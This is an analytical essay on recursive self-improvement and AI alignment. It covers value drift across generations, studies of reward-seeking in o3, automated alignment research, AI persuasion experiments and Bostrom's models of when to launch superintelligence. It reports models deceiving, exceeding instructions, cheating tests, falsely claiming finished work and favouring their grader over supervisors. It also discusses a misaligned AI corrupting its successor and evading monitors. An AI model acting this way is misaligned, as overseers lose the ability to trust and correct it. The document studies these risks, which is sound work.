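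PHP is a small example of how a well-understood danger can stay neglected. Thousands of companies benefit from its security whether or not they help pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to the others. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to fund its security. The foundation made the request on the day it released the emergency repairs, about two years after the audit found the first flaw.

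## Would an AI's aims stay acceptable as it builds its successors?

AI could help with many of these neglected problems, but only if people can rely on it to do what they want. With RSI, one reliable system isn't enough. Each system helps to build the next, so either acceptable aims have to survive every round or somebody has to notice when they haven't. (An AI's "aims" here are the results that its behaviour consistently tends towards. The word doesn't imply that it has feelings.)

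### Does greater intelligence bring better values?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human ethics perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict how people would try to stop it.

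The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would also be good. Soares and Bensinger recall in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that early arguments for orthogonality were meant to answer common claims such as "AGI will naturally be good." The best argument for this view is that people who think carefully often come to reject cruelty that earlier generations accepted, such as slavery. If moral truths exist, a more intelligent being should be better at finding them.

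But an AI would also have to act on the truths it found. A skilled con artist may understand other people's feelings better than most honest people. The people who turned against slavery on reflection already cared about others to some extent, and the arguments extended that concern. An AI without any such concern might understand every step of the same arguments and behave as before.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that bad aims are likely. Developers shape an AI's goals by training it on human writing and then on examples of good behaviour, and a more capable model may also make fewer innocent mistakes about what people want. But the thesis does mean that developers can't count on intelligence alone to produce good aims.

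An OpenAI model provided a small test of the optimistic view in September 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra should have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

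One model can't establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if better values came automatically with greater ability. Developers can also improve an AI's behaviour without making it more capable or much less useful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that reduced deception and nine other faults in small models while largely preserving their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

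### How a fault could pass to the next generation

Developers shape an AI's aims indirectly, through training that strengthens whatever earns a high score, and the score can be wrong. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a set-up in which an automated scorer checks only whether the model completed the task. Such a scorer gives the same reward whether the model completes the task honestly or by cheating. An AI that designed its successor's training could reuse a scorer with this flaw or write a new one with different flaws.

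Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that punishing the cheating developers detect can teach a model to cheat in ways their monitor can't detect. They instead channel what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

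The AI that tests a successor could also be flawed. Once AI systems are too complex for people to assess, each generation would probably have to test the next. If the tester misses certain kinds of dishonesty, a successor trained until it passes may keep exactly those kinds, and it would then test the generation after it.

Human experts could catch some of these faults, but under full RSI, fewer people would understand the work well enough to do so. AI can partly replace them. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Very good engineers had missed those bugs. But Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

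All of this could happen by accident, but a misaligned system might also corrupt its successor deliberately, for example by tampering with the training data, because a successor with the same aims would help to achieve them. Like its developers, it would have to pass its aims on to a system it might not fully understand. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that AI agents can already act together outside the limits of their task, but not that those agents had plans for their successors.

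### The odds over 50 generations

Small risks add up over many generations of AI. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of its aims changing in some harmful way, and nobody corrects the change. The chance of getting through 50 generations without a harmful change is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If checks catch nine in ten of these changes, the chance of an uncorrected one falls to 0.1% per generation, and the chance of getting through 50 generations without one rises to about 95%.

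In general, if d is the chance of drift in each generation, c is the share that checks catch, and n is the number of generations, the chance of no uncorrected drift is

(1 − d × (1 − c))ⁿ

| Chance of drift per generation | No drifts caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 77.8% |

Fifty generations would take twelve and a half years at one every three months, or less than a year at one a week. Without any checks, a 99% chance of no drift over 50 generations would require a risk of no more than about one in 5,000 in each generation. Nobody knows the real risk, so these figures only illustrate how it builds up.

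The formula assumes that the generations are independent, but they would share data, methods and tests. This can make it more likely that no generation drifts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the training method spoils every generation, and otherwise it spoils none. The chance of no drift is then 99% instead of 60%. But in the bad case every system would have the same fault, so no sound system would be left to detect it.

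Using several checks helps developers less if the checks share faults. Two independent tests that each miss one in ten cases of drift in an AI's aims will together miss one in a hundred, but if both tests miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and they still miss one in ten.

The risk could also grow as the systems become harder to understand. If the chance of an uncorrected drift started at 0.1% and rose by a tenth with each generation, the odds of 50 clean generations would be about 30%, compared with 95% if the chance stayed at 0.1%. But the formula treats every uncorrected drift as permanent, and a later generation might find and repair an earlier fault. Such a repair is less likely if the fault has also weakened the checks.

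### Models that learn to please their grader

The best recent evidence about flawed training concerns reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward, even if its developers want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

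In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one test, the first copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores its grader's wishes, the documents' claims about the grader should have little effect on its behaviour.

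The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before the extra training, so the main change was that it became much more honest once it had learned that honesty would score well. Developers could reward honesty, but the model's honesty would then depend on whether it expected the grader to be able to recognise a lie.

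A second set of tests used harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as its training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so it had not simply become more responsive to any document. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's wishes rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

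These o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how OpenAI's released version would behave. The trend also varied between evaluations, and it may not apply to all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model. Different training could explain this, or the effect could be less common than Højmark and colleagues fear. Their study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about how often it does.

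More safety training might not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns as much as an aligned model, so training doesn't favour the aligned one. Penalising a bad answer may only teach the model what that grader penalises. A reward-seeker could also score very well on alignment tests, which would make it difficult for one generation of AI to judge the next.

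### Why habits spread during training

Reinforcement learning makes a habit more common if attempts that include it earn more reward than attempts without it, even if the difference is small. In a simplified example, a model reasons about its grader in one attempt out of ten, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training makes the model's attempts resemble the previous round's successes, the habit's share grows from 10% to about 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty.

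Researchers have begun to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures how much each kind of training pressure makes a trait more or less common, and the researchers have tested it in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work across many tasks over tricks that help with only one type of puzzle. Seeking reward is one such general strategy, because working out what the grader wants can help with nearly any task.

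A simpler model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. This is awkward for developers, because they also use varied training to make AI more generally capable. However, this is a hypothesis from a toy model, and real models might learn other general strategies first, including honest ones.

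Training a model to show some good traits can also improve its behavior in other ways. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. The model also improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model, which also became better at resisting prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models, possibly because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

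### AI as an alignment researcher

The most hopeful answer to drift is that AI could make alignment research as fast as the rest of AI research. In an early example, Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak supervision, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. If the weak model scored 60 alone and the strong model scored 80 when trained on correct answers, the agents would have reached 79.4 and the humans 64.6. The nine agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000, according to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The human researchers had adjusted four existing methods.

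The agents had developed their methods on small models and data on which chatbot answers people prefer, and not all of the methods worked elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the size that Anthropic sells. The method had recovered 78% of the gap earlier, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method badly, so a better version might still work.

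The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. This is a warning for automated alignment research, because a misleading result about safety could do more harm than no result.

In a larger experiment reported in August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave Claude agents ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The best methods also reduced the faults on tests the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

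Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Comparing the agents' best method with the average human proposal favors the agents, and their advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%. The agents could also test and revise about 150 methods, while each researcher had up to eight hours to propose one and couldn't revise it. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so even a less impressive agent could be very useful.

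In the test most relevant to RSI, a weaker model tried to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive much more reinforcement learning, which a successor would probably go through. The agents also worked only on faults that people had already built good tests for.

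### When nobody can check the answer

Much of alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is secretly pursuing aims of its own. They argue that this plan could fail even if none of the agents tried to deceive anyone, because the agents might produce a convincing safety assessment with a serious mistake in it.

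Researchers can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but they can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to seize control and see whether it does. They have to infer what it would do from its honesty in tests, its internal workings or the behaviour of weaker models. Experts can disagree about such inferences, or all be wrong. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. Developers might discover a similar mistake about a powerful AI only after releasing it.

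Combining the evidence is also hard, because safety tests can share flaws. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the tests were independent, the model would pass all ten only once in ten billion times. But if there were even a 1% chance that all ten shared a flaw that made them pass it, the model would have at least a 1% chance of passing them all. AI agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share flaws.

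Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, so this alone doesn't show that people would do better. Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes would be harder to find, partly because they may not resemble human ones. Training an agent to win people's approval also removes only the errors that people notice. Early signs are not encouraging. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

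One possible solution is to train agents on work people can check and hope that their good habits carry over to work people can't. Another is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues consider these the leading options, but neither is ready. In the meantime, agents can take over research with clear measures of success, as Wen and colleagues also recommend. That would leave people more time for the rest, although they would still have to do it quickly enough to keep up with AI's capabilities.

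### Conitzer's objection

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that anyone understands RSI well enough to call it safe. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an AI safety event to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. The members suggested conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) concludes that they disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes.

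He describes three levels that AI might reach if RSI takes off. At the lowest, AI becomes much better at things like hacking and mathematics but mostly stays within computers. At the next, it also controls robots and factories, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the highest, it understands the world in ways that people can't grasp, so asking them to approve its plans would be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

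Each level calls for different precautions. Better cybersecurity might be enough for the lowest level but would do little about the highest. Conitzer knows of no good way to predict which level RSI would reach, and he suspects that few people have thought about it much. He wants a clearer way to think about these outcomes before RSI begins.

He thinks that leaving alignment entirely to AI does not avoid the problem. People would still have to create the AI that does all later alignment research, and they would have to do this last piece of alignment work without understanding what might go wrong. He considers automated alignment better than nothing if RSI is going to happen anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He also analyses RSI as a game between two developers who each decide whether to start it.

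Conitzer's argument is strongest against handing all the work to AI at once. If developers automated it gradually, they could study each new system before using it to build the next, and might learn which of his levels they were approaching. They would need enough time between generations to do this, and the freedom to stop if they disliked what they found. His argument doesn't show that RSI would go badly. RSI might stall, or good aims might survive every generation, but at present nobody can give a well-founded probability for either.

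## Could the problems on the way be left to the AI to solve?

If the optimists are right about alignment, and each AI system passes acceptable aims on to the next, they have a strong reply to people who worry about slow drug trials, new weapons or future dictators. They can say that work on these problems now is mostly wasted, because a far more capable AI will soon do it better and faster.

### The case for waiting

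For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand achieves little, since it can only help during the few years before the AI arrives. A hundred people working for three years do 300 years of work, which an AI workforce equal to a million researchers could do in under three hours.

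Early work can also focus on the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even someone trying hard in 1925 to foresee the next century's main challenges would have missed many of them.

Some people go further and deny that there will be a middle period in which AI is transformative but today's problems persist. They think that either AI progress will stall or superintelligence will change nearly everything. They find it inconsistent to predict that AI will make meat without animals cheaper than chicken but that farm lobbyists will then get it banned. A general intelligence, they argue, would also be better than people at campaigning, drafting laws and negotiating, so it could deal with the lobbyists as well as the biology. If they are right, there is no point in planning for a world that has both transformative AI and today's lobbies and regulators.

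This is a fair criticism of people who think of AI only as a way to do research faster. But it describes where the world ends up without addressing how long it takes to get there. If AI improves unevenly, there will be a middle period, and 2026 already looks a bit like one. AI was solving famous problems in mathematics in the same months that volunteers were falling behind on fixing the software flaws it had found. Even a two-year middle period would be long enough for a coup or a pandemic.

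### When waiting works and when it fails

It makes sense to leave a problem to AI if the problem can wait, capable and trustworthy AI will be available in time, and nothing irreversible will happen first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nanotechnology can be left for later, because they expect it to come late in an intelligence explosion. People can also sometimes delay a problem. For example, countries could agree to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System until AI has helped them work out fair rules for space.

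Leaving a problem to AI fails if the problem arrives before an AI that can solve it. AI of intermediate ability might help a politician or a chief executive take over a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI helping people who already have power starts from a stronger position than an AI acting alone. A later superintelligence could not be relied on to restore the balance of power, since the people who had seized power would control it.

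Early choices can also limit later ones. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may affect how many armed drones they build once AI makes the drones cheap. Treaties take years to negotiate. Political leaders and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when the hardest decisions come.

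Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each promised that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would leave the other 20% of the world's power and resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything, because superintelligence would make the world so rich that even 20% would be worth a great deal. But once one country had won, it would have no selfish reason to make the deal. The promise would have to be binding in advance, which they admit is very hard to arrange.

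### Four problems to wait for or start on

Most problems have some parts that can wait and others that can't.

| Problem | What could wait for better AI | What should start earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trial capacity | Better trial designs and analysis | Training staff, equipping hospitals, changing rules |
| Biological defence | Vaccines for particular new germs | Factories, protective equipment, outbreak detection |
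| Rules for sharing power | Better ways to check compliance | The agreement itself |
| Legal standing of digital minds | Much of the science and the detailed law | Cautious temporary rules |

Expanding clinical-trial capacity is a poor task to leave to future AI. Hospitals and staff take years to prepare, so new drugs would still have to wait for trials, however quickly AI designed them. Teslo also argues that trials produce the human data needed to train better medical models, so postponing them could delay the AI that was supposed to help. If AI progress stalled, patients would still benefit from the extra capacity.

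In biological defence, it makes more sense to build factories that could produce whatever vaccine AI eventually designs than to spend years designing one by hand for a germ that does not yet exist. One reason to have defences ready early is that an attack might come before the AI that could help to stop it, and the deaths would be irreversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a group reckless enough to threaten to use an engineered germ could blackmail everyone else.

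How to share power is the clearest example of a problem that shouldn't wait for AI to solve it. Nearly everyone in a democracy would now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power, the likely winners will have more reason to resist limits on it. AI could still make an agreement easier to reach. For example, two rivals could let AI delegates negotiate with full knowledge of both sides' secrets, report only the final deal and forget everything else. But an AI that obeys its owner can't help if the owner doesn't want a deal.

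The legal standing of digital minds is harder to classify. Better AI might help discover which systems can suffer, but it would not be a neutral adviser on its own rights. Waiting would also make rights harder to grant, because companies that had come to depend on millions of unpaid AI workers would fight any law that made them pay. But generous rights could be just as hard to withdraw. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people might give them less reason to seize power, but they also warn that more freedom could make a takeover easier. The best early step is probably modest protections that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

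### The experiments on AI persuasion

Waiting would be safer if a later AI could talk people out of their opposition. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" was partly right, because AI can already beat expert debaters.

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed.

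The most persuasive technique was to give people a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching, it lost its advantage over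 them. This suggests that AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information, faster.

When the researchers contacted many of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. However, the methods that changed the most minds didn't win the most signatures. AI changed views mainly among people who didn't support a cause, while the people it got to act were mainly those who already did. A campaign for new flats might therefore use AI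 to bring its supporters to a planning meeting, but that would not win over the homeowners who oppose it.

These experiments paid people to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a more ordinary setting by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support by about one percentage point, which could have been chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of attitudes, the quiet method had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

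The subject never came up for four in ten users in the quiet group, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. Users also found the chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it. A company could try harder, for example by training a model specifically to persuade, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice.

So AI is very persuasive when people agree to listen, but that is far from enough to remove every political obstacle. The AI in these experiments had no opponent, whereas both sides could use AI in a real dispute over housing or drug trials. A more worrying possibility is that an official consults the same AI adviser for hours every day. This could matter more than persuading the public, and none of these experiments tested it.

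### Would reform by persuasion be a good outcome?

If an AI persuaded a country to reform its drug trials, that would be weak evidence that the reform was good, because the same AI might also have persuaded the country to approve unsafe drugs. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and that inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

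Opponents of a reform also sometimes know something that its supporters don't. Residents may oppose new flats to protect the value of their homes, or because they remember the site flooding. An AI that could overcome both kinds of opposition equally well would make it easier to build homes, including on flood plains.

But human campaigners mislead people too, so AI persuasion could be an improvement if it were more accurate than what it replaced. Being accurate may not make it much less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information in the 2025 experiments, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Voters might be better informed than they are now if both sides of a debate had good AI, everyone knew who was paying for it, and independent checkers could correct its claims.

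The danger is greatest if only one side has the best AI, or if a few companies decide which causes their models will argue for. Even a good reform would then show that those companies could get the laws they wanted. The country might get faster trials but then find it much harder to refuse the next proposal.

### Helping people agree

AI can also help people reach their own decisions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds a simulated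 election to choose which drafts the group sees. The members vote, criticise the winner and receive revised versions.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards, and the AI produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. In the first round, the AI weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it tended to give minorities extra weight.

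But it is easier for people to endorse a statement than to accept a loss. A group might agree that "new housing should respect local needs" and still fight over individual buildings. One critic, Volpe, argues that designing a system to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another.

Less ambitious tools have been used more widely. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that runs video discussions without a human moderator. It manages the queue of speakers and privately prompts quiet people to contribute. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to this platform, to ordinary video calls with a human moderator or to meetings in person, and opinions shifted by similar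 amounts in all three. A trial in Nepal, where the technology was less reliable, had mostly similar results.

Human deliberation is still slow. The United States once spent 20 years consulting patients, doctors and other experts on a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. AI could have summarised their comments far more quickly, but the participants would still have needed time to understand one another. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention still limits what AI mediators can do, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should support human judgement, not replace it. It says that deliberation changes people's minds because they do the work of weighing other views, and that compressing this work would lose much of its value. This argument is more convincing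 for questions of value than for technical details, which people already leave to experts.

### Better forecasts

AI that predicts the results of decisions could help people notice problems earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment works with superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges this weakness.

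A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem because professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals' combined forecasts beat those of the best AI systems by 1.25 points on the platform's scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually did better than every AI system in the 2026 tournament.

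The forecasting questions were about the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Forecasting the effects of a new treaty on digital minds would be much harder, because there are few similar cases and the answer might take decades to appear. Good forecasts help only if leaders use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best public models. They also note that politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty, and an AI that flatters its user could be popular for the same reason.

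### Speeding up protective uses first

People could use AI to help solve these problems before superintelligence arrives. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) proposes speeding up the development of the AI applications that would do most to reduce catastrophic risks. Some of these, such as forecasting tools, would help people understand what is happening. Others would help rivals cooperate or would tackle particular dangers directly.

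Several kinds of early work could make these tools available sooner. Researchers could collect the data needed to automate alignment research, and future users could prepare to adopt a tool as soon as AI is good enough to run it. Companies and governments could also promise computing power to protective research before the competition for chips gets worse. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that one group can often do such work alone, while delaying a dangerous technology may require everyone's agreement. They accept that better AI will make some current work obsolete, so they favour projects that would become more useful as AI improves.

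Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, also consider the objection that speeding up any use of AI might speed up AI as a whole. The risk depends on the tool. A dataset on how germs spread indoors would do little to make AI more capable in general, but an automated researcher built for safety work could probably also build more powerful models. A tool for finding weaknesses in defences could also help attackers if it leaked.

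Project Glasswing shows the value and limits of this approach. Early access to a powerful model gave defenders a head start in finding software flaws, but they would have gained more if someone had also hired enough people to fix them.

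## Is it better to hurry, to slow down or to prepare first?

Slower AI development would give defenders more time to prepare, but sick people whom better AI could save would also wait longer. Whether a delay is worth it depends mostly on how much safer it would make AI and whether rival developers would wait too.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but will probably die soon without it. Waiting for a better surgeon might make the operation safer, but the patient could die in the meantime. People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that this comparison wrongly assumes a safe alternative, since about 170,000 people die every day and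 everyone now alive will die within some decades if nothing changes.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it then raises average life expectancy if

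(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

The 97% figure means that a 3% chance of an enormously long life can outweigh a 97% chance of immediate death when the outcomes are averaged, not that such a risk is acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

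His next model includes that option. The table shows how long people should wait to maximise their average life expectancy, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first column is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
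| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme.

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, but some of the results change a great deal between reasonable sets of assumptions. For example, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if people are moderately averse to risk as well, the best wait is about four years.

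In a more elaborate model, safety research is most productive just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligent work, because they can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing before wide use ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If the system were five years away and the initial risk were 20%, the best pause would be roughly four to nine months, but he had to assume how much researchers would learn during it. RSI complicates this advice because a company could hold back the system's release while using it to build its successor. A pause would have to cover that internal use to do much good.

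The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy. The models include only the interests of people who already exist, and he names several ways a real pause could differ from an ideal one.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would end death completely, and only people now alive count. If it were delayed by a year, about 0.75% of them would die in the meantime. The delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore justify a year's wait, but cutting it to 9.5% would not.

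The threshold is a little lower when the risk is high (about 0.6 percentage points with a 20% risk), because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. It is also lower if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths.

Bostrom's basic model makes delay look considerably more expensive than this. In that model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

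(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom derives m₀ from an average remaining lifespan of 40 years, which gives 2.5% a year. But the world's population is fairly young, so the share that dies each year is less than a third of that.

If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 19% under Bostrom's death rate, but to about 6% under the present death rate. From an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is 8 months under Bostrom's rate and about 11 years under the present one. Eleven years is somewhat of an overestimate, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. Still, Bostrom's shortest waits seem to depend heavily on his simplified death rate.

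### Counting future generations

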